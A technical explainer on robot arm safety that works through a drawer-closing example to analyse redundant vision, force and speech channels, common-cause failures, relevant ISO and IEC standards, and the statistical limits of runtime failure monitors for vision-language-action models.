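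If the two channels failed independently, the engineer could avoid nearly all of this work. She could test each channel separately to 97.5% confidence, which takes about 3,700 closings per channel, and multiply the two limits. This would give a limit of one in a million with 95% confidence, after 7,400 closings instead of three million. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated for automated driving, a direct test of a car's perception would need 1.5 trillion labelled images, while testing two independent channels would need only 52 million. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels raises that to about 37 billion.

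To claim the saving, the engineer has to show that the correlation is low, and this is where the shortcut breaks down. At the drawer it has to be about 0.001 or less. The typical error of a measured correlation is roughly 1/√N, so to rule out a correlation above 0.001 with 95% confidence, even when the measured value is exactly zero, the engineer needs

N ≈ (1.645 / 0.001)² ≈ 2.7 million closings

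where 1.645 is the number of typical errors that corresponds to one-sided 95% confidence. This is almost as many as the three million closings of the direct test, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that the same holds for other target rates. The reason is that the correlation shows up in joint failures, and independent channels produce only one of those in a million closings. The formula is rough for such rare events, since the whole test would contain about three joint failures, but the order of magnitude is right.

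Their result applies to an engineer who waits for both channels to fail by themselves. An engineer can also cause the first failure on purpose. Betschinske and colleagues, who assessed ten ways of shortening road tests for driver assistance and automated driving, describe a method from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing is broken. It splits the rate of a dangerous event into two factors:

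rate of dangerous event = rate of trigger × probability of dangerous event given the trigger

The engineer may estimate the two factors in separate tests, and the combined confidence is at least 100% minus the two tests' error allowances. At the drawer, the trigger is a visual miss, and about 3,700 closings without one show that vision misses the finger less than once in 1,000. The engineer then blinds the camera and closes the drawer on the dummy at full speed. If the force layer works in about 74 such closings without a failure, its failure rate is below one in 20. Together, the tests support a joint rate below one in 20,000 with 95% confidence, using fewer than 3,800 closings instead of 60,000.

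This is a much better test than waiting, but it works only if the staged misses resemble real ones. Capping the lens doesn't affect the force layer, whereas a real miss might come from a power dip that also delays the stop, and 74 closings with a capped lens would not reveal that delay. Betschinske and colleagues raise a similar concern about recordings from an older system, which can bias the second factor unless the engineer shows that they match the new system's conditions.

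Betschinske and colleagues accept that redundancy between parallel channels can reduce the amount of testing, provided that the channels share no failure modes or that the statistical model accounts for the dependence. In both cases, the engineer needs to analyse the inside of the system. This requirement is the only point on which they rate the approach negatively, because a simplified model of the system makes it easier to overlook a dependency. With a VLA, such an analysis is hard even for the manufacturer, since nobody can tell from its weights which inputs would make two of its outputs wrong at once.

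They also describe two models that other researchers have used for redundant car sensors. The binomial model treats the sensors' errors as independent, while the beta-binomial model lets the failure probability vary between situations, as it does with the supply voltage in the example above. For two sensors, the beta-binomial model gives a joint failure rate of p² plus the variance of that probability. In the voltage example the variance is 0.000099, and adding p² gives the one in 10,000. The model makes the dependence explicit, but the engineer still has to measure it to estimate the variance.

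Some published scores look like independence calculations and aren't. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, give each sensor in a self-driving car a contribution q between 0 and 1 and combine them as

score = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Two sensors that each contribute 0.9 get a combined score of 0.99. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent sensors works. Ferreira and Fallahi state that their score is not a probability, that it does not assume independence, and that engineers have to model common causes separately. A reader who saw "0.99" in a safety report without that explanation could easily think it meant a 1% chance of failure.

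### Causes that channels share

Staging realistic failures requires a list of what can go wrong. A common-cause failure is one event or defect that disables or misleads several signals at once. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of vehicle cameras, laser scanners and radar into five groups by origin:

- Hardware faults, such as a cracked lens or a worn-out laser.
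- Environmental faults, such as fog or dirt on a protective window.
- Calibration faults, such as a sensor that vibration has shifted on its mount.
- Software faults inside the sensor, such as late timestamps, lost data or a crashed driver program.
- Synergistic faults, in which two different faults make each other worse. For example, a crack in the lens lets in moisture, which then scatters the light.

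Every hardware fault on the list belongs to one kind of sensor, but rain, a shifted mount, late timestamps, lost data and a crashed driver program can each affect all three kinds. Using different kinds of sensor therefore protects well against broken parts and less well against the other faults.

Calibration faults that develop gradually are especially hard to notice because the system keeps working while its sensors drift out of agreement. The researchers also published a program that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data, including one that makes a camera repeat its last good image. At the bench, the repeated image could show an empty gap long after a hand has moved into it. Because the program handles each sensor's data separately, an engineer who wants to imitate a common-cause failure has to schedule matching faults in several recordings.

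Possenti and colleagues do not cover force sensors or speech, and they deliberately leave out errors by the neural networks that process the readings. Applied to the drawer, with these gaps filled, their approach suggests the following shared causes:

| Shared element | Effect on vision | Effect on the force layer |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The program pairs the image with the wrong drawer position | A check against predicted friction expects the wrong force |
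| Calibration | The program looks for the gap in the wrong place | The slow final stretch starts too late |
| Power supply | The camera restarts and the program keeps the old image | The sensor restarts and treats the current push as zero |
| Computer | Images wait in a queue | The stop command leaves late |
| Neural network or training data | The network has never seen a finger in a gap | It has never felt one either |
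| Gripper | The finger is out of sight | The drawer arrives at full speed |

The calibration row shows how one small accident can defeat two protections even when both programs and both sensors are working correctly. Suppose the robot calculates the width of the gap from its joint angles and slows down for the last 25 millimetres. If somebody knocks the cabinet 20 millimetres closer to the arm, the robot slows down only 5 millimetres before the drawer closes, so the drawer hits a finger 15 millimetres thick at full speed. The image program uses the same stored cabinet position to find the gap, so it searches 20 millimetres away from the gap's true position.

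A power dip is more dangerous if the robot recovers from it. Force sensors need a zero point, and some programs set it at start-up. If the arm is pressing with 30 newtons at that moment, every later reading is 30 newtons too low, so a 140-newton limit at the wrist doesn't trigger until the actual force reaches 170. The engineer can prevent this by letting the program set the zero point only when the hand is free. Running the force stop on a separate controller with its own power supply can break several of the other links.

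Values calculated from one measurement also share its errors. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the errors in position and speed from a camera-based tracker were correlated, partly because the tracker calculates speed from position.

If a vision-language-action model (VLA) is the only thing that turns images, words and force readings into movement, the whole network is a shared cause of failure. A fault in its last layers corrupts the response to every signal. Adding a second network doesn't help if both learned from the same demonstrations, none of which included a finger. Of the differences Gottschalk and colleagues tried with a single shared image, only training data mattered much, so separate data is more useful than a second design. But that data has to include fingers, or at least dummy fingers, in gaps.

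The gripper can cause a joint failure without being defective. "Once in 1,000" is an average over all closings with a finger present, and vision always misses the finger when the gripper covers it. If the gripper covers the finger in one of every 50 such closings, vision fails in at least one in 50. With the full-speed link, the joint rate is then at least 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. A list of broken parts would not include this cause, because the gripper has to be at the drawer front for the robot to do its job.

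Voting among the channels would make the gripper's effect worse. In a two-out-of-three vote, the robot stops only if at least two channels indicate danger. If three independent channels each miss the finger once in 1,000 closings, the vote fails about three times in a million. But when the gripper blocks the camera, the colleague across the bench can't see the finger either. The vision and language signals are then both consistent with a stuck drawer, and they outvote the force sensor, the only channel that responds to the finger. Letting any one channel stop the arm avoids this but causes more false stops.

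Removing a dependence between channels is usually easier than measuring it. If the robot always slows down for the last stretch, as recommended earlier for the drawer, a visual miss no longer changes the speed at which the force layer works. The engineer can check this by running closings with the camera blinded. About 3,700 without a failure would show that the force layer fails less than once in 1,000 even after a visual miss, and would bring the estimated joint rate for that cause back to one in a million. Each of the other causes needs its own test or design measure.

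Deliberate interference can also mislead several signals at once, so the analysis has to include it.

### How standards credit several channels

Machine builders have long faced this problem with pairs of switches and relays. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, deals with it through a checklist. In the 2015 edition, a design with two channels needs at least 65 out of 100 points:

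| Measure against common causes | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 |
| Different technologies or designs | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and the like | 15 |
| Components with a good record | 5 |
| Analysis of failures and their effects | 5 |
| Training of the designers | 5 |
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
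| Resistance to heat, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

The checklist is quick to apply and draws attention to real causes. Several rows of the drawer table, such as a shared power supply, would affect the score. But a design with two identical channels can still reach 80 points. Only the analysis of failures would be likely to reveal the full-speed link or the gripper, and designers can skip that analysis and still get 95. A passing score is therefore a reason to believe that the designers have dealt with the usual electrical and mechanical causes, but it does not establish that a camera and a force sensor fail independently in a particular task.

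Engineers often express the remaining dependence as a beta factor, the share of one channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other. For small p, it has the same role as ρ in the formula above. With a beta factor of 2%, a common assumption for designs that have passed such a checklist, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 closings would fail together about once in 50,000, which is 20 times the rate for independent channels. The full-speed link corresponds to a beta factor of about 5%, and with a slow-reacting arm the beta factor would approach 100%.

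Sensors that have to recognise people can also fail to detect somebody when nothing is broken. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the technical specification IEC TS 62998-1, addresses this problem for sensors that protect people. The IEC is turning it into a full international standard and circulated a draft, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), on 6 February 2026. Voting closed on 1 May.

Both versions have a clause on fusion, in which an integrator combines several safety sensors into one system. The integrator can't simply carry over the properties of the individual sensors. The clause covers the combined system's limits of use, detection capability, coverage zone, behaviour under environmental influences, response time and performance class, and it ends by requiring new verification and validation.

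A fused system can respond more slowly than the force sensor alone. Suppose the system at the drawer waits for the next camera image before it acts on a rise in force. At 30 images a second, the wait can last 33 milliseconds, but at a speed of 100 millimetres a second, the force on the finger passes 140 newtons after 19 milliseconds. An engineer who took the response time from the force sensor's data sheet would miss this delay. The draft defines a "failure to danger" as an inability to perform the safety function within the stated response time, so a correct reading that arrives too late counts as a failure.

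The performance class is a grade that corresponds to the levels in the general standards for machine control. The draft contains a table of the highest class a system may have after two sensors are fused, which limits the credit for adding the second sensor. In a worked example on equipment that handles containers in harbours, *Safety of machinery* treats determining the class after fusion as a separate step from determining the class the application requires. The same order makes sense at the drawer, where the engineer should first decide how reliable the protection of the finger has to be and then ask what the combined sensors achieve.

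Besides a measurement or a decision, a safety sensor can pass on what the IEC calls confidence information. Under the draft, a fault inside the sensor should trigger a fault reaction, while errors in detection should show up in the confidence information. For the camera at the bench, a broken lens is a fault inside the sensor. When the gripper blocks the view of the gap, the problem is one of detection, so that part of the image should get a low confidence, and the program that sets the speed could then slow the arm. This helps only if the confidence falls when the view is blocked. The networks of Gottschalk and colleagues made some of their most strongly correlated errors when their confidence was highest.

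Part 3 of the series, from IEC (2023), gives guidance on algorithms that combine measurements from several safety sensors and produce confidence values. It covers sensor technologies that work in different wavelength ranges. For other technologies, it refers to the general procedure in Part 1, which would probably apply to a wrist force sensor.

The force sensor may not belong under this standard. According to the draft's introduction, safety-related sensors return the machine to a safe condition before a person can get into a hazardous situation, but the wrist sensor responds only once the drawer is pressing on the finger. A manufacturer could more easily justify the force stop under ISO 13849-1, as a safety function that limits contact force, and use IEC 62998-1 for the camera. The assurance case would then need a separate argument for the combination, because neither assessment alone covers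 the full-speed link.

### Whether language could count as a channel

Speech fits these requirements badly. The draft of IEC 62998-1 defines detection as "determination of the presence and/or value of a physical property", which must be a measurable property of the observed object. A camera with a clear view of a finger measures light from it, but a microphone that picks up the words "it sticks" measures a sound that is not a property of the finger.

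Engineers can test a voice stop by playing thousands of recordings of the word "stop" at different distances and noise levels, and measuring how often and how quickly the program recognises it. If the word itself is what the robot must detect, the manufacturer could then specify the limits of use, the response time and the detection rate, as for any other sensor. Good results would show that the robot reliably recognises "stop" when somebody says it.

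It would not show how often somebody says it when a finger is in the gap. The worker may cry out without using a word the program knows, or may be in too much pain to speak clearly. The draft includes minimum probabilities for correct detection or decision, and nobody can guarantee such a probability for a frightened person. An emergency stop button has the same limitation, and ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows the button only as an addition to other safeguards.

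Failures of the language channel are also far from independent of failures in vision and force. People tend to comment when a drawer stalls, and a trapped finger can make it stall, so the remark "push harder" is more likely in the closings where the force layer has to work. If the remark can raise the speed or force of the next push, it adds a link like the one between vision and speed. Suppose the colleague says it in half of the closings with a hidden finger, and the force layer fails once in 20 closings without the remark and once in 10 with it. The force layer's average failure rate after a visual miss then rises from 5% to 7.5%, and the joint failure rate rises from one in 20,000 to about one in 13,000, so adding the language signal would make the robot more dangerous.

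The engineer can still let a recognised "stop" halt the arm, provided that no remark can raise the speed or force that the safety functions allow. Under that rule, the language channel can prevent some injuries without adding a new way for the force layer to fail. In the joint-failure calculation, however, the engineer should set the language channel's failure probability to 1, because no lower number is defensible for a colleague who cannot see the finger.

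## Detecting failure while the robot works

Thousands of tests closing the drawer on a dummy finger before the robot starts work may not cover every hand position and every sticky runner. Many robots therefore carry a runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot's signals while it works and either warns of dangerous or failing behaviour or interrupts it. In the drawer example, a monitor's value depends first on what kind of event it detects.

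### Anomalies, task failures and dangerous events

An anomaly is a departure from the way the work normally goes. Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, define it as an observable deviation from the expected course of the interaction between the robot and the objects it handles. A task failure is an outcome, such as a drawer that is still open when the attempt ends. A dangerous event is a situation in which somebody will probably be hurt unless something prevents it. Each can happen without the others:

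| At the drawer | Anomaly | Task failure | Dangerous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runner sticks briefly, then the drawer closes | Yes | No | No |
| The drawer moves normally, but the time limit runs out | No | Yes | No |
| The worker pulls a hand out just before the drawer shuts | No | No | Yes |
| The drawer stalls on a finger | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers mostly build monitors for anomalies and task failures, because they can record hundreds of them without hurting anybody. Detecting these failures does not show that a monitor can detect danger, though the results can be presented that way. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, presents its alerts as a way for robots to interact safely with their surroundings, but its training labels record only whether the robot finished its task. Suppose a robot is closing a drawer. A monitor that detected every unfinished task would miss a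 case where a worker pulled a hand out in time and the drawer closed. It would also raise the same alarm whether the drawer was blocked by a swollen runner or a finger.

### Departures from normal data

The simplest monitors learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when the signals differ too much from them. Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee (2025), in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts*, built one for a robot that pushes a spring-loaded gripper down over a box. They used six successful runs to fit a statistical model that predicts the contact force from the position of the robot's hand. While the robot works, the monitor raises an alarm if the gap between the measured and predicted force, relative to its usual spread, is larger than any in the training runs.

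A second detector classifies the camera image as matching the scene expected before the movement, the scene expected after it, or neither. It then compares this with how far the movement has progressed. Each detector outputs a confidence with its result, and the program uses the result with the higher confidence.

In the box task, the force detector alone raised its alarm an average of 1.20 seconds after an anomaly began, and the camera detector alone took 1.23 seconds. Together they took 0.47 seconds, because each detected some anomalies sooner than the other did. The camera showed early that the gripper had missed the box, while the force readings changed as soon as a defect blocked the gripper's slides. In a second task, pouring juice, some liquid ran down the neck of the bottle and dripped outside the glass. The forces stayed normal, so only the camera detector could detect the spill.

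This is good evidence that force and vision are complementary for detecting anomalies. The gain was in speed rather than accuracy. In the box task, the pair classified 88.1% of moments correctly, and the force detector alone classified 88.8% correctly. The rule for combining them would also be dangerous at the bench. During one pouring run, the camera detector classified the scene as normal with high confidence, which overrode a false alarm from the other detector. If the gripper covered the finger, the same rule could override a true alarm. Also, 0.47 seconds is a long time for a finger to be compressed, because at 10 millimetres a second the drawer would travel 4.7 millimetres, more than twice the compression that brings the force to 140 newtons.

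### Signals inside the VLA

*SAFE* feeds the features from the VLA's last layer into a network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. *SAFE* found that features from failing runs tend to fall in the same region even when the tasks differ, so one detector might work for many tasks. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond.

They tested it with three VLAs on two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm. In simulation, on tasks it had not been trained on, the better of two versions gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

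Such a monitor takes little compute and needs no additional sensors, but it can only use what the VLA has already extracted from its inputs. If the VLA doesn't use the wrist force, its internal numbers may contain no information about the finger.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so an engineer can show it the scene and ask whether the robot has succeeded. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trains one to compare images from before and after each step of a task. Recordings of failures are scarce, so the researchers created some by disturbing movements in a simulator and others by pairing recordings of successful real robots with the wrong instruction.

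*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to give verdicts during a step, not only after it. It uses the instruction and a short history of camera images to estimate which phase the task is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds contact data. Its monitor for a simulated humanoid robot receives six images and a summary of what has moved and what is touching what.

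| Monitor | Tested on | Failures found | Successes accepted | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacaud and colleagues | Recorded steps | 76% | 91% | 0.68 s per judgement, or 4.3 s with written reasoning |
| Ajith and colleagues | A real robot packing reels | 15 of 18 | No false trigger in 40 trials | 0.18–0.20 s per judgement |
| Periasami and colleagues | A simulated humanoid | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 | About one check a second |

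The trials are small, so the true error rates are uncertain. With three misses in 18 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 38% at 95% confidence, and with two in 50 it could be as high as 12%. With no false triggers in 40 trials, the false-trigger rate could still be as high as 7%.

Pacaud and colleagues' model caught 96% of the failures in which nothing had moved, but only 61% of those in which the right object had ended up in the wrong place or state. In a check of 300 written explanations, the model's answer always matched its reasoning, and most mistakes began with a wrong description of the picture. Contact is especially hard to judge from images. The humanoid's monitor mistook three safe approaches for collisions because the hands looked close to the box, even though its inputs included contact data.

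A monitor that scores well at tracking the phases of a task can still be weak at detecting failures. When Ajith and colleagues increased the number of labelled training runs from 52 to 100, the share of moments assigned to the correct phase rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%. Average precision for failures, a score that rewards ranking real failures above false alarms, rose from 46% to 72%. An assessor who saw only the phase scores could not tell which monitor was better at detecting failures.

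Detecting a failure correctly can still lead to harm. When Pacaud and colleagues' monitor detects a failed step, the robot tries again, up to three times. In simulation, these retries raised the success rate at closing a bottom drawer from 6% to 20%. At the bench, the monitor could correctly detect that the drawer had not closed, and the retry would press on the finger again.

### Predicting unsafe situations

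The study closest to measuring danger is about mobile robots: *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026). Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues took 25 recordings of robots driving among people and obstacles, and labelled each of 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mostly by distance. They then tested whether three general-purpose vision-language models could assign the same labels without special training. Some versions also received motion and laser-scanner data.

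The best version classified about 73% of the frames correctly. But almost 72% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored nearly as well. No version recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

Farooq and colleagues also asked a more useful question, which is whether a "potentially unsafe" verdict came early enough to act on. They calculated the warning time a robot needs as

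T(required) = T(reaction) + T(braking) + T(margin)

and counted a warning as too late if it came with less time than this to spare. They counted it as too early if it came more than a further one to five seconds before that, depending on how generous they made the window.

Two versions gave some warning before 84 of 86 unsafe events, but few warnings came at a usable moment. Another version did best on that measure, with 19 of 86 under the most generous window. It gave 49 warnings too early and 11 too late, and missed seven events.

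How much a too-early warning should count against a monitor is debatable. A robot that slows down ten seconds before it meets a person has still slowed down, but a monitor that warned all the time would also give a warning before every event, and the two versions with the highest coverage labelled only 54% and 57% of frames correctly. The monitors used open models of modest size, and larger ones may do better. The scoring method matters for the drawer because "gave a warning before 98% of unsafe events" and "gave a usable warning before 22%" can both describe monitors from the same experiment.

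### Predicting the images and forces of a planned movement

A VLA usually plans a series of movements at once, so a monitor can examine the plan before the arm carries it out. MAIA, which Qiao and colleagues published in October 2026, predicts what the cameras and the force sensor would register if the arm followed the plan.

The CRIA dataset provides recordings that show exactly when things go wrong. It contains 2,852 runs of 18 tasks with a real arm, including plugging in connectors, wiping a vase, pressing switches, pushing blocks along a track and pulling a drawer open. Three cameras recorded 30 images a second and a wrist sensor recorded 120 force readings a second. Each task has at least 50 successful demonstrations, 50 demonstrations with anomalies and 50 runs by the VLA π0.5. Annotators marked every video frame as normal or anomalous, and 1,817 runs contain at least one anomaly. The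 labels describe the interaction, not the outcome, so a run in which the robot overcame a brief jam counts as both successful and anomalous.

The monitor has two parts. The first is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. It receives the recent images and forces, the instruction and the next 50 planned movements, which cover about 1.7 seconds. The network combines each planned movement with the force history, so the same push can lead to different predictions depending on the earlier contact forces. It then predicts the next forces and a compressed form of the next images.

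Qiao and colleagues trained this first part only on normal behaviour. They then froze it, ran it on normal and anomalous recordings, and trained a small second network to detect upcoming anomalies from its predictions. The second network outputs the probability that an anomaly will occur within the 50 steps and the share of those steps it will take up. Unlike a residual check, it can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong.

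Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates. Sensitivity is the share of anomalous time windows that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of normal windows that do not. Guessing gives 0.5. They trained the monitor on 13 tasks and adapted it to five new ones with ten runs each:

| Signals used | 13 familiar tasks | Five new tasks | Pulling a drawer open (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
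| Images | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.624 |
| Images and planned movements | 0.665 | 0.648 | 0.637 |
| Images, planned movements and force | 0.765 | 0.710 | 0.631 |

Knowing the plan did not help by itself, because the same small movement can be right in one state of contact and wrong in another. Adding force data resolved much of that ambiguity, especially in wiping, where the monitor must detect whether the tool is still touching the surface. For the drawer, force data made practically no difference. This result comes from one task with 30 test runs, so it does not show that force data is useless for drawers. However, an assurance case for the bench could not use the average of 0.765.

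On the familiar tasks, MAIA anticipated 46% of anomalies. An anomaly counted as anticipated if an alarm began within the 50 steps before it and lasted until the anomaly started. The median lead time was 28 steps, or about 0.9 seconds. For the drawer, MAIA anticipated 38% of anomalies, with a similar lead time.

In the same comparison, the balanced accuracy of *SAFE* fell from 0.724 on familiar tasks to 0.495 on new ones, which is about chance. MAIA scored 0.710 on the new tasks, but part of its lead came from having ten runs of each task, which *SAFE* did not get. Without them, MAIA scored 0.615. Qiao and colleagues also retrained *SAFE* to recognise anomalies, although it was designed to detect task failures. In *SAFE*'s own tests, the ranking measure fell much less, from about 82% to 78%. The drop is still a warning that a monitor's score may not be reliable for a different kind of event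 or a new task.

Finally, Qiao and colleagues used the monitor to choose between plans for a real arm. The VLA proposed eight plans, and the arm began the one with the lowest predicted probability of an anomaly. Over 540 trials with each method, task success rose from 52.6% to 61.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, the monitor never stops the arm, so if all eight plans would close the drawer on the finger, the arm still carries out the one rated least likely to be an anomaly.

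### How many alarms are true

A balanced accuracy of 0.765 does not reveal how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how common the event is. It does not fix the sensitivity or the specificity either, since 0.95 and 0.58 have the same average as 0.765 and 0.765. Suppose that both are 0.765, that the monitor detects danger as well as it detects anomalies, and that 1% of time windows at the bench are dangerous. Of 10,000 windows, 100 are dangerous and about 77 of those set off an alarm. Of the 9,900 safe windows, 23.5% do so too, which makes about 2,327 false alarms. The share of true alarms is

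0.01 × 0.765 / (0.01 × 0.765 + 0.99 × 0.235) = 0.032

or about 3%. In the dataset, where about a fifth of the frames are anomalous, the same calculation gives about 45%. The monitor has not changed, only the rarity of what it is looking for. At a real bench, danger is probably far rarer than 1%. If it occurred in one window out of 10,000, about one alarm in 3,000 would be true.

Qiao and colleagues evaluated three windows a second. At that rate, there would be about 40 false alarms a minute. The slow last stretch of closing the drawer takes two and a half seconds, or about seven windows. If errors in different windows were independent, about 85% of ordinary closings would set off an alarm in that stretch. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but the arm would still stop too often for use on a production bench.

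An engineer can lower the rate of false alarms by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but the detector will then miss more events. If 1% of windows are dangerous and the sensitivity stays at 0.765, the specificity would have to be 99.2% for half of the alarms to be true.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction is a popular way to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Suppose the engineer records 99 ordinary closings with nothing in the gap and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, she sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If the next ordinary closing comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any monitor and any distribution of scores.

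*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during a run and calibrates it on successful runs. This bounds the rate of false alarms in new successful runs, but not the rate of missed failures, because the calibration included no failed runs. A monitor that output random numbers could satisfy the same guarantee while catching 5% of failures.

*SAFE* describes a score that crosses a 5% threshold as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" of 95%, but this does not mean that 95% of alarms are real. Suppose a finger is in the gap in one closing out of 1,000, and the monitor catches 76.5% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In 100,000 closings, there would be about 77 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.5% of alarms would be real. The 5% bound also may not hold for a new task, because its ordinary runs may score differently from those used for calibration.

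To bound the misses, an engineer has to calibrate on dangerous runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver-warning system and a grasping robot, using a simulator to model what would happen next. The method keeps the share of unsafe situations without an alert below a chosen ε and needs as few as 1/ε examples. If the threshold is the lowest score among N dangerous runs, a new dangerous run has at most a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring lower and being missed. One experiment in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) had 25 unsafe drone flights, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1 in 26, or about 4%.

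The drawer is a favourable case because dangerous runs are easy to stage with a dummy finger. At 10 seconds a closing, the 999 runs needed for a miss rate of one in 1,000 would take less than three hours. That miss rate is an average over all the calibrations the engineer might have made, though, and in one calibration out of 20 the true rate would be above three in 1,000. The dummy closings also have to resemble the accidents in the position of the finger, the load in the drawer and what the camera can see.

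A low miss rate may bring more false alarms than anyone will accept. If the monitor cannot distinguish closings with a finger present from empty ones, the lowest score among the dangerous runs will be below almost every ordinary score, and a threshold low enough to catch that run will set off the alarm at nearly every closing. Conformal calibration can set the threshold for the miss rate the engineer wants, but it cannot make the scores more informative.

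### How much risk a monitor can remove

Suppose a monitor anticipates a share c of the dangerous events, and the robot's response prevents harm in a share s of those. If nothing else changes, then

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − c × s)

Even if the response to a detected failure always worked, MAIA's 46% detection rate would leave 54% of the risk. The 38% rate for pulling a drawer open would leave 62%. By comparison, a force layer that fails once in 1,000 closings on a finger removes 99.9% of the risk.

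Halving the risk would be worthwhile, and an alarm raised after an anomaly has begun may still shorten the time a finger is squeezed. But the halving assumes that incidents involving fingers are as predictable as jams and slips, and the dataset contains no such incidents. If the monitor mainly anticipates events that the force layer would have handled anyway, the combined system is hardly safer than the force layer alone. A shared cause can also disable both at once.

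For the hidden finger, c is probably close to zero, because until the drawer touches the finger, the monitor receives the same inputs as when the drawer closes with nothing in the way. After contact, the force passes 140 newtons within 187 milliseconds, even if the drawer moves at only 10 millimetres a second. MAIA's evaluation windows are 333 milliseconds apart. The monitor of Ajith and colleagues takes about 190 milliseconds to produce one output and has no force input. A simple force threshold in the safety function would have triggered long before either monitor.

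### What a safety claim would require of a monitor

These numbers will probably soon be out of date, given the pace of new work. In November 2026, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) presented a monitor that reads several layers of a VLA, with bounds on both false alarms and missed failures. On unseen tasks, the bounds held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. The monitor also predicts the type of failure, so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. *ReAP* (October 2026) moves from recognising failures in images to predicting the risk of a planned action.

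This is progress on the weaknesses described above, but a bound that holds in 86% of runs still fails in about one run in seven, and these bounds cover only task failures. The monitors are also far from reliable enough to serve as a safety function. One that misses 54% of events would have to reduce its misses more than 500-fold to miss only one in 1,000. Progress is also uneven across kinds of task. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how reliably vision-language models judge a robot's success, names contact-rich assembly as a gap that future models should close. It does not yet include force readings, although several of its source datasets contain them.

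It is better to write down what counts as success, so that a new monitor can be tested against it. For a robot arm closing a drawer, the claim could be that the monitor stops the arm before the force on a finger between the drawer and its frame exceeds 140 newtons. The monitor would have to do this in at least 999 of 1,000 closings with a finger in the gap, at speeds of up to 10 millimetres a second.

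This claim is about a specific danger, so scores for anomalies and unfinished tasks do not count as evidence for it. The test has to use dummy fingers, including some behind the gripper. About 3,000 gripper closings on them without a miss would support the claim at 95% confidence. An alarm counts as a miss if it comes too late for the arm to stop. As in the reliance test, the engineer measures the force with the gauge on the dummy and raises the safety function's force limit so that the safety function does not stop the arm first.

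A separate claim has to cover false alarms, because workers will switch off a monitor that raises too many. If the drawer closes 300 times a day and the workshop accepts one needless stop a day, no more than about 0.3% of ordinary closings can set off the alarm. If each closing spans seven windows, the specificity in each window must be about 99.95%, compared with 76.5% in the example.

If the finger does not affect the signals early enough, improving the network alone will not meet the first claim. The monitor would need another sensor, such as a camera with a view behind the gripper or a pressure-sensitive strip on the edge of the drawer front. With such a strip, a fixed threshold on its reading may be enough to meet the claim without a learned monitor.

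The claim also holds only for the version of the monitor that the engineer tested. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) proposes monitors that keep learning after deployment, which could help them adapt to worn runners and new drawers. But once a monitor has changed, the result from its 3,000 test closings no longer shows how often it misses a finger. The manufacturer would have to freeze the part that the safety claim relies on, or repeat the test after each update.

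## What the robot should do when signals conflict or disappear

A residual check or a runtime monitor can detect that the signals disagree, but the finger is no safer until the arm moves differently. The best response depends on which signals disagree and on whether the drawer is already touching somebody:

| Pattern at the drawer | Candidate response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows no hand, but force rises early | Stop pushing, back off a few millimetres, wait for someone to check the gap | A drawer that merely sticks stays open |
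| Camera shows a hand near the gap, but there is no contact | Close at 10 millimetres a second, or wait until the hand leaves | Lost time, including after false detections |
| Colleague says "push harder" while force rises | Back off as in the first row, and announce that something may be in the gap | The colleague may shove the drawer shut by hand |
| Image missing or too old | Treat the gap as unknown and close slowly | Every closing takes longer |
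| Force reading missing or frozen | Do not start a push, and back off if already touching | No contact work until someone repairs the sensor |
| Microphone dead | Continue under the fixed limits, with a warning light | A shouted "stop" has no effect |

The colleague's remark makes the announcement necessary, though it does not change how the arm should move. If the robot reports only "force limit reached", the colleague may lean on the drawer and injure the worker.

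Losing the camera is less serious than losing the wrist sensor, because the slow last stretch and the force stop both work without images.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping when in doubt is a good rule while the arm isn't touching anything, because a needless stop then only causes a delay. But once the drawer is pressing on the finger, stopping can prolong the injury. In the earlier example, an arm closing the drawer at 10 millimetres a second came to rest with about 107 newtons on the finger, and that force remains if the arm holds its position. Cutting the power may not relieve the force, because many arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off.

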